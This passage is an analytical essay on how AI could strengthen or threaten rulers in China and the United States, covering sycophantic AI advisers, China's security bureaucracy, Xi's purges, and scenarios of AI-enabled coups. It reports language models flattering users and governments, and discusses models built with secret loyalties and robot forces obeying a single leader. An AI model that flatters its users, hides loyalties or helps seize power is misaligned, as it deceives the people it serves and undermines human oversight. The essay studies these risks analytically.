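Other uses of AI would make the problem worse. In Egorov and Sonin's model, rulers pick less competent advisers when repression is more effective, except where they don't repress the opposition at all. Power is worth more to a ruler who seldom faces a challenge, so he takes fewer risks when choosing advisers. Software that helps the police prevent protests could therefore leave the leadership with worse advice. An AI assistant could also turn a mediocre adviser into an expert on when the ruler is vulnerable, which would make him easier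 for the opposition to bribe. That follows from the model, though Egorov and Sonin do not discuss AI.

### Would an AI adviser flatter him?

Language models often flatter ordinary users. Companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants also trusted the flattering answers more. These experiments did not involve ministers or generals, but powerful people probably like agreement at least as much as others do.

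A model can also flatter a government when nothing suggests that an official is asking. Fortune (2026) reported on an audit that tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Claude models with 6,051 prompts about 37 countries. Countries with less press freedom tended to get more favourable descriptions in their main language than in English. *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT praising Mao Zedong more when asked in Chinese. This is probably because much of the text in those languages comes from places where the state controls what people publish.

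Chinese models also have to satisfy the censors. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Stanford political scientist Jennifer Pan told Truex that DeepSeek had erased her plans for a family trip to the Great Wall when the conversation reached Mao. An official who would notice a deleted answer might still miss one that was too optimistic.

The Chinese rules cover services offered to the public, so the leadership could order a franker model for its own use. This would help if the leaders wanted frank answers. Someone would still have to decide which unwelcome facts the model could report, and might have to explain that decision when it reported that one of Xi's favourite policies was failing.

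### Data that is harder to fake

Governments can collect some data without relying on what people are willing to say. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, told the American ambassador that he judged his province's economy by its electricity use, rail freight and bank loans, because the official output figures were "man-made". Satellites, sensors and payment records now provide far more data of this kind, and AI can analyse it quickly. Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex that a government that uses machines to gather information might depend less on people whose interests differ from its own.

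There is good evidence from air pollution that automated monitoring can give rulers more accurate information. Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that reported levels of one major pollutant rose by 35 percent immediately after China automated its monitoring stations, apparently because local officials had been under-reporting it. Some officials still tried to lower the readings after automation. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton gauze into the monitors, and a court convicted them in 2017.

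Such data is most useful for physical facts, especially when the central government controls the instruments and can check one against another. During the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed some 30 million people, provincial officials hid the true state of the harvest. Satellite images would have made hiding it much harder. But better instruments would not have made Mao willing to accept bad news. He purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for telling him about the hunger.

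Payment records and similar data are less useful for working out what people think. They can show that a town is spending less, but not whether people there blame the mayor, the banks or Xi. Officials can also tamper with a system after it has collected its data. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that during a 2022 banking scandal in Henan, local officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to protest. Anyone in Beijing who took the codes at face value would have mistaken a bank run for a health risk.

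### A president surrounded by loyalists

An American president can also appoint loyalists who tell him what he wants to hear. The 2025 order that agencies buy only "ideologically neutral" models might lead companies to build models that contradict him less, though there is no clear evidence that it has. But a president usually has less to fear from losing power than an autocrat does. Egorov and Sonin (2024) note in *Authoritarian Institutions* that a new leader in a democracy has little or no power over the fate of the old one. So a president has less reason to choose loyal advisers over competent ones in order to survive, though he may still do it out of vanity or because experts keep blocking his plans.

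Democracies still make terrible mistakes. Egorov and Sonin give the example of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the government badly underestimated what the war's aftermath would cost. The war harmed Iraqis, but they point out that it did not threaten stability in the United States the way Saddam Hussein's and Putin's wars threatened stability in their own countries.

Losing office has also become personally riskier in the United States. After his first term, Trump faced four criminal cases, two of them brought by federal prosecutors under his successor. In 2025 his Justice Department charged James Comey, a former FBI director and a critic of his, though a judge dismissed the case that November. If each side comes to expect prosecution when it loses, American presidents will have more reason to value loyalty over competence. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling that former presidents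 have broad immunity for official acts reduces their risk of prosecution.

American officials who produce unwelcome numbers may also worry about their jobs. In August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after a weak jobs report. He said the figures had been rigged but offered no evidence. The dismissal gives federal statisticians some of the same reasons to please their superiors that county officials in China have. But payroll companies, state governments and regional Federal Reserve banks publish their own figures, so federal statisticians would find it much harder to publish a false figure without being caught.

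The president may therefore be badly misinformed while much of the country can see that he is. This public awareness gives Americans a better chance than people in China have of correcting a failing policy. It offers less protection against a sudden military decision, because much of the relevant intelligence is secret and the president can act long before the next election.

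## Who controls AI inside the Chinese party-state?

Xi Jinping gets information about China through agencies that compete for money, rank and his attention. The same agencies run most of the state's AI. They want different things from it, so it is misleading to treat "China" as a single actor that uses AI to control people. A city government, for example, may want a system that keeps bad news from Beijing, while Beijing wants one that detects when local officials are hiding it.

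### The agencies and what they want

| Body | What it controls | What it wants from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Most of the police, identity records, camera networks | To find people and predict unrest |
| Ministry of State Security | Spies, counterintelligence, state hackers | To steal secrets abroad and catch spies at home |
| People's Armed Police | Paramilitary troops for riots and emergencies | To know early where to send them |
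| Party discipline commission | Investigations of party members and officials | To find hidden wealth and disloyalty |
| Cyberspace Administration | Rules for online platforms and chatbots | Censorship that the platforms carry out themselves |
| Army | About two million troops | Faster decisions in war, with officers still in command |
| Local governments | Grid workers, local databases, much of the police budget | Quiet streets and a good record |
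| Private AI companies | Models and engineers | Contracts and permission to sell to the public |

The last column is partly inference from each body's job, since none of them publishes a frank account of its motives.

The Ministry of Public Security is unusually powerful, according to the Asia Society (2024), because it is the institution most directly responsible for order on the streets. In 2017, China's retiring security chief briefed members of the Politburo Standing Committee on using AI to predict threats to social order, as Schwarck (2017) reports in *Behind the Golden Shield*. The ministry has also been trying for years to combine its data. *Smart Policing with Chinese Characters*, by the newsletter writer netaskari, describes a major effort that year to get the "notoriously fragmented" provincial police bureaus to merge their records. The ministry has since moved further into regulation,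 and police inspections now explicitly cover data processing and algorithms, according to MLex's *China expands police cybersecurity inspections of data, algorithms under new rules* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration regulates both as well, so companies have to satisfy two regulators.

The Ministry of State Security also overlaps with the police. It pursues dissidents and has its own officers, local branches down to the township level, and legal powers to make companies cooperate. In 2016, Costello's *Chinese Intelligence Agencies* described China as having more a collection of independent agencies than an intelligence "community".

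Outside estimates of the size of the People's Armed Police differ. *Transforming China's National Security Architecture in the Xi Era* (Wuthnow, 2022) gives a range of 500,000 to 1 million, while *China's People's Armed Police Presents a Significant Force Multiplier During Armed Conflict* (Carberry, 2025) puts it at about 1.5 million. Who can give the force orders matters more than its size. Provincial leaders could once call it out, and in February 2012 Bo Xilai, the party chief of Chongqing, used it in an attempt to seize his former police chief. Since January 2018 the Central Military Commission has had full control, although local officials can still ask for the force's help.

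The discipline commission's AI matters most to the elite because it targets officials. Freedom Bunker's *Turning The Knife Inward* (2026) cites the commission's own totals of almost 8 million people punished since late 2012 and 680,000 disciplined in the first nine months of 2026. The commission has promised to "leverage technology" to do more. The state supervisory body that shares its offices can hold a suspect for up to six months without a lawyer.

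The Cyberspace Administration relies on companies to do most of its work. Since March 2020, its rules have required platforms to police content that "undermines ethnic unity", as Lopez notes in *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law*. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025) finds that the Party has also created markets that reward private companies for inventing better censorship tools. These companies have little reason to care which agency gains control of AI, because a firm that sells a monitoring system to the police in one province can sell a similar one to discipline inspectors in another.

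### A harsh state that struggles to coordinate

In the 1980s, the political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied how China made decisions about energy, including the Three Gorges dam. They found that authority below the top leaders was so divided that large projects needed years of bargaining. Ministries and provinces held the same rank, so neither could give the other orders. Scholars use the term fragmented authoritarianism for this kind of state, which can be harsh towards its citizens and still be unable to make its own offices cooperate.

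Data gives officials one more thing to bargain over. If the police want records that a health department holds, they have to persuade the department, offer it something, or find an official above both of them who has time to settle the matter. The department has a good reason to refuse, because people who need its records have to treat it with respect. Cvrk (2026) predicts in an opinion piece, *The Limits Of Control*, that the fused system Beijing wants will become "a patchwork of fiefdoms" for this reason.

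Xi has restructured the leadership of the security services and the military. In 2013 the Party created a National Security Commission, which he chairs, and every province, city and county now has a local version. He removed the head of the commission that oversees the police and courts from the Politburo Standing Committee. In 2016 he broke up the army's four general departments, which had become semi-independent, into 15 smaller bodies under the Central Military Commission. Auditors, discipline inspectors and military prosecutors now report upwards separately, so it is harder for generals to control what Xi hears.

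Much less has changed at lower levels. According to Wuthnow, the local security commissions meet only two or three times a year, and Xi can give each subject only a little of his time. Xi seems to agree that there is a problem. ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) reports a speech, published in October when he had been in power for almost 14 years, in which he complained that officials ignored some directives or carried them out wrongly. So fragmented authoritarianism probably describes decision-making under Xi less well than it did under Deng, but it still describes how decisions are carried out.

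### AI as a workaround

RAND's *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (2026), by Jake Rinaldi and Shanshan Mei, similarly concludes that Xi has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy underneath. The security services have responded with "intelligentization", their word for building AI into their work. The new platforms are supposed to show Beijing more and let it intervene earlier, while the police, intelligence, paramilitary and disciplinary bodies stay separate. Rinaldi and Mei call this a workaround rather than a restructuring.

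A platform that copies data from two agencies is appealing because everyone keeps their job. If Xi merged the agencies instead, one of their heads would lose his job and both staffs would resist. But with the platform, the same people still enter the data.

Rinaldi and Mei read Chinese-language material from inside the security system, including journals published by the armed police and the two security ministries, party-state planning documents, and writing from the academies that train security staff. They chose sources for relevance rather than at random. The sources describe platforms that detect corruption, monitor sensitive people and their networks, and warn of unrest. The Ministry of Public Security has built the most, including systems that profile the whole population. Other agencies have narrower tools for their own tasks.

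The study looks closely at two kinds of work, the first of which is fighting corruption. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported on "Zero Trust", an earlier anti-corruption AI system that some 30 counties and cities had tried since 2012. It compared more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption such as suspicious property transfers, and could check satellite images to see whether a village had built the road it was paid to build. It had caught 8,721 officials, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Several local governments then switched it off. One plausible explanation was that officials were uncomfortable with the technology.

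The second is stability maintenance, the official term for preventing protest and disorder. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes systems that combine street cameras, satellites, noise sensors, social media posts and reports from social services to help the police predict trouble. A family dispute recorded by a social worker could then affect how the police treat a later complaint about unpaid wages, a connection no single agency would have made before.

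RAND's main warning is that these platforms shift the state's weaknesses without removing them. A central platform creates a single point of failure. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what he said were the Shanghai police's records on a billion people for ten bitcoin, then about $200,000. The authorities never confirmed the leak, but reporters checked some entries with the people named in them and found them accurate. Stealing the same records from hundreds of separate police stations would have been much harder.

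Acting earlier also produces more false alarms, which are hard to recognise as false. Suppose software predicts that a man will travel to Beijing to protest, and police keep him at home. They can record the absence of a protest as a success whether or not he planned to go, so an inaccurate system can appear accurate.

The third weakness is that local officials still have strong reasons to manipulate the data. AI may catch them when two departments report different numbers for the same thing, but it has more trouble when all the departments in a county agree to report the same false number.

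### What police journals cannot show

An article in a police journal can show what security officials think AI is for, which problems they admit to, and what their superiors allow them to say. It can't show how many police stations use a system, how often its alerts are right, or whether officers read them. People who write about a project in such journals often helped to build it and want a promotion, so they may describe a pilot as normal practice, and few will report that a system went unused.

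This bias makes complaints about agencies that won't share data more believable, because a police author has little to gain from inventing them. The finding that the bureaucracy remains fragmented is therefore probably sound, but claims about what the platforms can do deserve more doubt. Procurement records and job advertisements, which ASPI used, are better evidence that an agency spent money, though it may not use the software it bought. The best evidence would be a comparison of alerts with later events, which the Chinese security services are unlikely to publish.

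### The red health codes in Zhengzhou

In the best-known case of local misuse of a data system, Henan officials gave red health codes to bank depositors in 2022. The codes involved no AI. Several small banks in the province had stopped letting customers withdraw their savings that April, and many depositors who lived elsewhere in China planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. The red codes, which they discovered in June, kept them off public transport and could send them into quarantine. Relatives and travel companions who had no money in the banks kept their green codes.

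Depositors complained online, and the story spread across the country. Within about ten days, the city's discipline commission announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom had not come to Zhengzhou. The commission punished five officials. The most senior, Feng Xianbin, was a deputy head of the party commission that oversees the city's police and courts, and he also had a leading role in the city's Covid controls. The announcement said that he and a colleague had acted without authorisation, but nobody outside the Party can check whether anyone above them knew.

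The red codes didn't work for long. On 10 July, hundreds of depositors protested outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where men in plain clothes beat some of them. The authorities then started repaying people with smaller deposits.

The case supports RAND's point about local incentives. The leadership wanted health codes to control an epidemic, but Feng used them for a different problem. With a more capable system, he could have used a more convincing medical excuse, or targeted only the depositors most likely to organise the others.

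But better software could also have helped Beijing catch him. A program that compared red codes with test results would have found more than a thousand healthy people with accounts at the same few banks, and could have alerted Beijing before the depositors raised the alarm. Beijing would have needed access to raw records that the local government could not edit first. Who can see and change the records may therefore matter more than how capable the model is.

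### The danger from colleagues

Officials like Feng and most protesters are a nuisance to Xi personally, but the people most likely to remove a dictator are those who work with him.

The political scientist Milan Svolik examined how authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008. He found 303 who left by non-constitutional means and for whom he could establish what happened. Insiders, such as other members of the government or the security forces, removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32. Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, 20 were assassinated, and foreign intervention removed 16.

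The 68 percent figure is not Xi's chance of falling to a coup, because the count leaves out leaders who died naturally or left office under the rules, and it includes many military regimes, where coups are common. But Chinese history fits the pattern. No uprising has yet removed a leader of Communist China. In October 1976, a month after Mao's death, other leaders arrested his widow and three of her allies. Deng Xiaoping and other senior figures later pushed aside Hua Guofeng, Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang.

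Party leaders have long worried about their own organisation. *Introduction to China's core executive* (Heilmann, 2016) observes that Westerners tend to look for conflict between the state and society, while the Party worries about losing its hold on its own members. *The Chinese National Security State Emerges from the Shadows to Center Stage* (Cheung, 2020) describes a 2016 speech in which Xi accused five senior figures of conspiring in "political activities". One had run the domestic security services, and two had been the army's most senior generals. Little is known about what they did, and Xi had an interest in making his rivals sound dangerous.

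### From party rule to personal rule

Under party rule, a leader has to keep enough of his colleagues content, because together they could remove him. AI could make it harder for them to organise. This could help him move to personal rule, in which he, rather than the party as a body, controls appointments, policy and the security services.

Plotting against a leader is dangerous because every new member might give the plot away. Suppose a plot needs ten people, and each has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, by talking carelessly or by informing. If these chances are independent, the plot has about a 60 percent chance of staying secret. If the leader then uses software to read officials' messages and track their movements and spending, and this raises each person's chance of exposing the plot to 20 percent, the chance of secrecy falls to about 11 percent. Few sensible people would join a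 plot with those odds, even though the software would miss most individual plotters.

Once the leader's colleagues can no longer credibly threaten him, he has less reason to consult them or keep promises to them. He can promote people with no following of their own. He may also need fewer inspectors and informers, who could bargain with past leaders because of what they knew.

Cost would not stop him. At the price and volume assumed earlier for a whole population, a small model could read a day's communications of the Party's 100 million members for about $100,000, and those of the 376 people elected to the Central Committee in 2022 for less than 40 cents.

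Experienced politicians would adapt. They know how the security services work, and they can meet in person and leave their phones at home. But avoiding surveillance can itself look suspicious. If two generals switch off their phones for the same three hours every week, a program could flag the pattern, though they may have an innocent reason.

The greater difficulty for the leader is that somebody has to run the software. In 2012 the New York Times reported that officials in Bo Xilai's Chongqing had used surveillance meant for criminals to listen in on a visiting anti-corruption official's phone call to Hu Jintao, then China's leader. An AI system that could read every senior official's messages would give its operators much more information, and one of them might use it in an AI-enabled coup.

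Rival AI systems within the party-state could make both personal rule and a coup harder. If the police, state security, the discipline commission and the army each kept their own data and models, no one agency would see everything, and an agency that discovered a move against its allies could warn them. This fragmentation makes China harder to govern, but it might also protect the elite from a single ruler or his security chief.

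Dividing AI surveillance among separate agencies would not necessarily protect the elite from Xi. Leaders have often had rival agencies spy on one another, and Xi's reforms of the army created separate channels that all lead to him. Four incomplete systems that all report to Xi may be safer for him than one complete system, because he can compare them and no single chief can deceive him. Separate systems protect the elite only if the people who run them can sometimes refuse his orders. To do so, they would need some control over their own budgets and appointments, and some confidence that he could not simply arrest them.

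### What the purges suggest

Xi has recently arrested many such people. The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin. The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) describes what happened to the other five. Defence minister Li Shangfu disappeared from view in August 2023, and the Party expelled him in June 2024. It expelled He Weidong and Miao Hua in October 2025. In January 2026 the authorities began investigating Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. By February, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had counted more than 100 senior officers removed since 2022.

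The Party has expelled civilians too. The Central Committee's meeting in late October confirmed 33 expulsions, 16 of them of military figures, according to Freedom Bunker. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) lists 162 full members and 117 alternates as present. The total of 279 is down from 315 a year earlier and from the 376 elected in 2022, though not everyone absent was in trouble. Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore estimates that the Party has expelled about a fifth of the full members, which he calls unprecedented since the reform era began (The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*).

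The purges are easy to read as a sign of Xi's strength, since a leader with serious rivals would have found it harder to do what he did. He removed the army's most powerful officers, and no unit is known to have resisted. The Central Committee then approved the expulsions of its own members, which Chen sees as an endorsement from the Party as a whole that prepares the way for Xi's fourth term. Xi also put Zhang Shengmin, who had led the military's anti-corruption work, on the Politburo. The specialist Neil Thomas says nobody else has joined it between party congresses since 1994 (Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*).

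The purges also suggest that Xi feels insecure. He had promoted most of these men himself, after a decade of anti-corruption campaigns. In January 2022, Wuthnow listed Zhang Youxia among the trusted associates Xi had placed in key positions, and noted that they had known each other since childhood. The official notice of Zhang's expulsion accused him of disloyalty and "forming cliques". If the charge is true, Xi's closest ally in uniform was organising behind his back; if it is false, Xi either misjudged him or no longer dared to leave an able general in place.

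Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that the purges reflect Xi's distrust of human commanders, and that the army is turning to AI in the hope that machines can make up for them. However, when Lim searched more than 145,000 articles in the officers' own newspaper, he found that the number insisting on a human commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. That was somewhat faster than the growth in AI coverage overall, from 967 articles to 2,513. Lim acknowledges that a keyword count of an official newspaper can't show what officers think in private. But officers have a reason to keep repeating the point, because they are harder to purge if machines can't replace them.

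Many decision-makers in the Chinese army are also beginning to see that integrating AI will be difficult and could create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026).

Xi evidently has the power to remove almost anyone, but he may still have good reason to fear the people he hasn't removed. Each purge may even increase the danger to him, because those who remain have seen that loyalty and a long friendship with him did not protect Zhang Youxia.

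There is no public evidence that AI played an important part in any of this. The known tools were investigators, detention and confessions, which Stalin also had. So Xi has come a long way towards personal rule without needing AI. AI may make such rule last longer and depend less on inspectors. Xi's recent promotion of an inspector to the Politburo shows that he still depends on them.

### The 2027 congress and the succession

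The Party will hold its next congress in the second half of 2027. The congress will choose a new Central Committee, which formally approves the Politburo, its Standing Committee and the military commission. Most observers expect Xi to win a fourth five-year term. He is 73, would be 79 at the end of that term, and has no visible successor.

Xi's appointments to the military commission should give some indication of how he intends to rule. If he fills it with experienced commanders and lets them keep their posts, collective leadership of the army will have partly recovered. If the commission stays at two or three members, or if he fills it with inspectors, his personal rule will look more firmly established. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that newly promoted generals have already taken over key commands, although acting or unconfirmed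 officers seem to hold many other senior posts.

The appointment of a civilian vice-chairman of the commission would be the clearest sign of a planned succession. Xi got that post in 2010, two years before he became leader. It would be harder to interpret if Xi named no successor. He might feel secure enough not to need one, or he might fear that officials would start taking orders from the younger man. Before the last congress, Wuthnow warned that choosing an heir could weaken Xi while he was still in office.

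If Xi died or became seriously ill without an heir, rivals could compete for control of the surveillance systems. Other leaders may prefer to return to collective rule after Xi, because they have seen how dangerous a strongman can be to them. Whoever held files on all of them could try to stop that. In 1953 Stalin's security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, controlled the secret police and probably had the best files in the Soviet Union, but his colleagues arrested him with the army's help within four months of Stalin's death.

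## Is a one-party state or a democracy easier to take over with AI?

Beria's colleagues could arrest him because they found generals and soldiers willing to do it. If the troops in Moscow had been machines that obeyed only Beria, his colleagues would have had nobody to send. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power illegitimately by relying on AI for work that once needed many human supporters. The group could be a president and his aides, a few generals, or the managers of an AI company.

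*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how someone could use AI to take over a country. It considers AI that does not exist yet, which would be better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They think such AI could help someone seize power in an autocracy or a democracy, though they wrote their safeguards for democracies.

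### What would make a coup easier

Davidson and colleagues name three risk factors: AI staff loyal only to the leader, secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

A leader could introduce loyal AI staff openly. In one scenario, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put his directives first, with minimal checks on whether an order is legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but he goes ahead and the courts let him. In another, an army hurriedly buys robots during a confrontation with a rival. It trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but doesn't settle which comes first when the two conflict.

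The Chinese army already answers to the Party, so Xi would not have to explain why its machines should too. His difficulty would be with colleagues who wanted the machines to obey the Party as a whole, not him personally. An American president would have to win a legal argument. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that the framers of the constitution clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military but did not foresee robot soldiers. He isn't confident that the text would rule out a robot army that obeyed only the president.

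Davidson and colleagues worry most that the heads of AI companies could build secret loyalties into their systems, because one company's systems could end up in many institutions at once. Both China and the United States face this risk, since their armies are likely to buy AI from private developers. In China, a rival security agency could also build in secret loyalties. The hidden aims that researchers have given models in experiments so far are crude and easy to discover.

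Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI far stronger than anything their opponents have. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and those developers to let fewer of their own people use the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic did something similar in spring 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, to its own staff and selected partners such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase. It had good reasons, and the restriction probably made serious cyberattacks less likely, but it also meant that one company decided who could have the model.

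A leader who wants to take over his own country needs better AI than his opponents at home have. Xi could therefore benefit from exclusive access to China's models even if they stayed half a year behind America's.

### Fifty officials or five

Suppose a leader gives an illegal order that requires 50 officials, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.95^50, or 7.7 percent. If AI does most of the work and the order requires only five officials, the chance rises to 77 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a large enough group of officials can stop an order even if each of them would probably obey.

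Real officials don't decide independently whether to support a coup. In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, Naunihal Singh argued that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so they support whichever side they expect to win. This is why plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. Davidson, who finds the argument fairly convincing, described another common tactic on the AXRP podcast. A plotter calls the senior commanders together, tells them they have all agreed to the coup, and waits to see whether anyone objects. Each commander who stays silent makes it riskier for the next one to object.

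This changes the arithmetic. Suppose that half the time the leader looks likely to win, and each official then has a 0.1 percent chance of refusing. The other half of the time he looks likely to lose, and each has a 9.9 percent chance of refusing. The average chance of refusal is still 5 percent, but all 50 officials now comply 48 percent of the time. If AI replaces 45 of them, the remaining five all comply 79 percent of the time. The replacement still helps the leader, but by much less than in the first example, because a large group whose members follow one another was a weaker safeguard to begin with.

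People's tendency to back the likely winner can also save a democracy. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent soldiers into the parliament building. Many of them were slow or reluctant to act, and within about three hours 190 lawmakers had voted unanimously to end martial law. After that, anyone still helping Yoon could see that he was likely to lose.

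The simple calculation also leaves out that a leader can replace people who refuse. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy left office rather than do it, and the next official in line carried out the order. But their departure caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned within ten months. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters. His superiors replaced him, a military court jailed him, and his troops went in without him. The refusals didn't stop the order in either country, but the American public heard about them at once and could respond.

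Copies of the same AI model would behave even more alike than soldiers do. If one copy obeys an illegal order, thousands probably will, so an army of 10,000 robots running one model might offer little more protection than a single official. But if that model reliably refused such orders, the leader couldn't get around the refusal by dismissing one robot and trying the next.

### Three routes to power

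| Route | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup: someone uses military AI to seize the government while other forces stand aside | Xi already commands the army. A general would have to get past political officers, inspectors and rival agencies. | The president lawfully commands the forces. A general would need machines that ignored both the president and the law. |
| Privately built force: someone uses AI to design and build weapons outside the regular forces | The authorities could arrest a company's managers early on. The head of a security agency would have a better chance. | Large companies have more money and freedom, but would find it hard to conceal the factories. |
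| Autocratisation: an elected leader removes the checks on his power step by step | There is no elected leader. The nearest equivalent is a move from party rule to personal rule. | A president could use AI to outmanoeuvre opponents and replace officials, but courts, states and elections could interrupt him. |

A military coup may need very few troops if the rest of the army stays out of it. Davidson and colleagues cite the 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Davidson thinks controlling a tenth of a robot army might be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for designers, because having the robots do nothing in such a crisis looks like the safe choice.

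The most speculative route is a takeover by a company that builds its own military force. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that automates its research, makes years of technological progress in months, and fills factories with robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to build thousands of small drones and uses them to seize the capital. Davidson doesn't know of any weapons manufacturer that has staged a coup. A manufacturer would have needed soldiers to use its weapons and competitors to join in. Advanced AI might remove both obstacles, but the company would still need land, electricity and raw materials in quantities that somebody would notice.

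A Chinese company would probably not get that far. After Jack Ma gave a speech criticising financial regulators in October 2020, the authorities halted the record share sale of Ant Group, the company he had founded, and he stayed out of public view for months.

Autocratisation is the route with the most recent precedents. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI, a president could, for example, have every donor to his opponents audited without passing a new law. They also warn that a government that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies rather than people's wages would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as often happens in countries that depend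 on oil revenue.

### The case that China is more exposed

An American president who wanted AI systems loyal to him in every agency would need money from Congress, companies willing to supply them, and judges who would not stop him. He would also have to win the next election or find a way to avoid it. Xi faces none of these obstacles in the same form. China has no independent courts or competitive national elections. A Chinese company that refused to build what he wanted could not expect a judge to protect it, whereas Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court.

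Davidson told AXRP that countries like China and Russia are at "very large risk" of an executive coup, in which the head of state removes the remaining checks on himself. He said their leaders have already "accomplished the first half or more" of the steps. He put the risk for the United States at about 10 percent, a subjective estimate that he called "very made up". He had roughly multiplied the probabilities of two uncertain steps, about 40 percent each, and then wondered whether the total should be higher because a president or a company could each attempt a coup.

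His view of China is plausible, but the remaining half of a takeover may be harder. The remaining checks on Xi are colleagues and security chiefs who know how purges work and have good reason to watch what he buys. Xi would also have to trust the army to install machines that made its own generals dispensable. But secrecy would help him, because Chinese officials who objected might not know how many others agreed with them. An American president would face hearings and leaks about his robots.

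### The case that the United States is more exposed

The most capable AI systems appear first in the United States, where three companies build them. If AI ever becomes good enough to help someone seize power, a few American executives and officials will probably be the first who could use it that way, before anyone has much experience preventing it.

This argument is weaker for a coup that relies on robots. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. It also dominates the manufacture of small drones. So Chinese factories are better able to build the machines for such a coup, even if American companies develop the AI that is best at planning it.

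The United States also has less practice in guarding against coups. The Chinese army has political officers alongside its commanders, as well as inspectors and rival agencies watching for disloyalty. The American system relies more on soldiers' beliefs. They swear an oath to the constitution and expect their colleagues to keep it, which Davidson thinks would make it extremely hard for a president to get their help in a coup. Machines would uphold the constitution only if somebody designed them to. Automation could therefore remove America's main protection, while China could apply some of its existing precautions, such as separate chains of command, to machines.

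China's precautions guard against everyone except the leader. The US president is also a greater danger than anyone else, because he lawfully commands the armed forces. However, he has to share control of armed men with fifty governors and thousands of police chiefs.

A company coup is mainly an American risk, and it would be very difficult. A modern army uses hundreds of different systems, and Davidson doubts that a company could be sure of controlling enough of them. Investigators might also discover an AI's secret loyalty years later. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested another deterrent, which is that an executive who knows an AI can hide its loyalties should worry that it's hiding them from him. Davidson replied that a company ready to release a powerful model has already accepted most of that risk, though he agreed that worried executives would hesitate before putting it in control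 of weapons.

### Likelihood and loss

People arguing these two cases often miss each other's point, because the case for China is mostly about how concentrated power already is and the case for the United States is mostly about how much that would change. China's leader needs fewer further steps to gain full control, but others also have less power left for him to take. In the United States, voters, judges, governors and legislators would all lose their say.

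Suppose a takeover is four times as likely in China, but an American one would take power away from ten times as many people. The expected loss would then be larger in the United States. Nobody knows the real numbers, but someone could accept that China's leader is more likely to succeed and still reasonably worry more about America.

The countries also differ in how easily people could reverse a takeover. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that had to give up power because so many people were dissatisfied with it and the country could not run without their cooperation. In 2023, Polish voters removed a governing party that had spent eight years weakening the courts. China's last return from personal to collective rule came only after Mao died. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could prevent all of these kinds of reversal, because machines could replace striking workers and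 enforce a ruler's wishes indefinitely. A takeover in either country would therefore be far more dangerous after widespread automation than before it.

China therefore seems easier for its present ruler to take over completely. In the United States, more kinds of people could attempt a takeover, including executives who have never held office, but more people could also stop them.

### How Dario Amodei ranks the dangers

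Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ranked the actors who might use AI to seize power in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on 26 January 2026. He put the Chinese Communist Party first because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a working surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI came second, other autocracies with large data centres third, and AI companies fourth, though he admitted that including AI companies was awkward for the head of one. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

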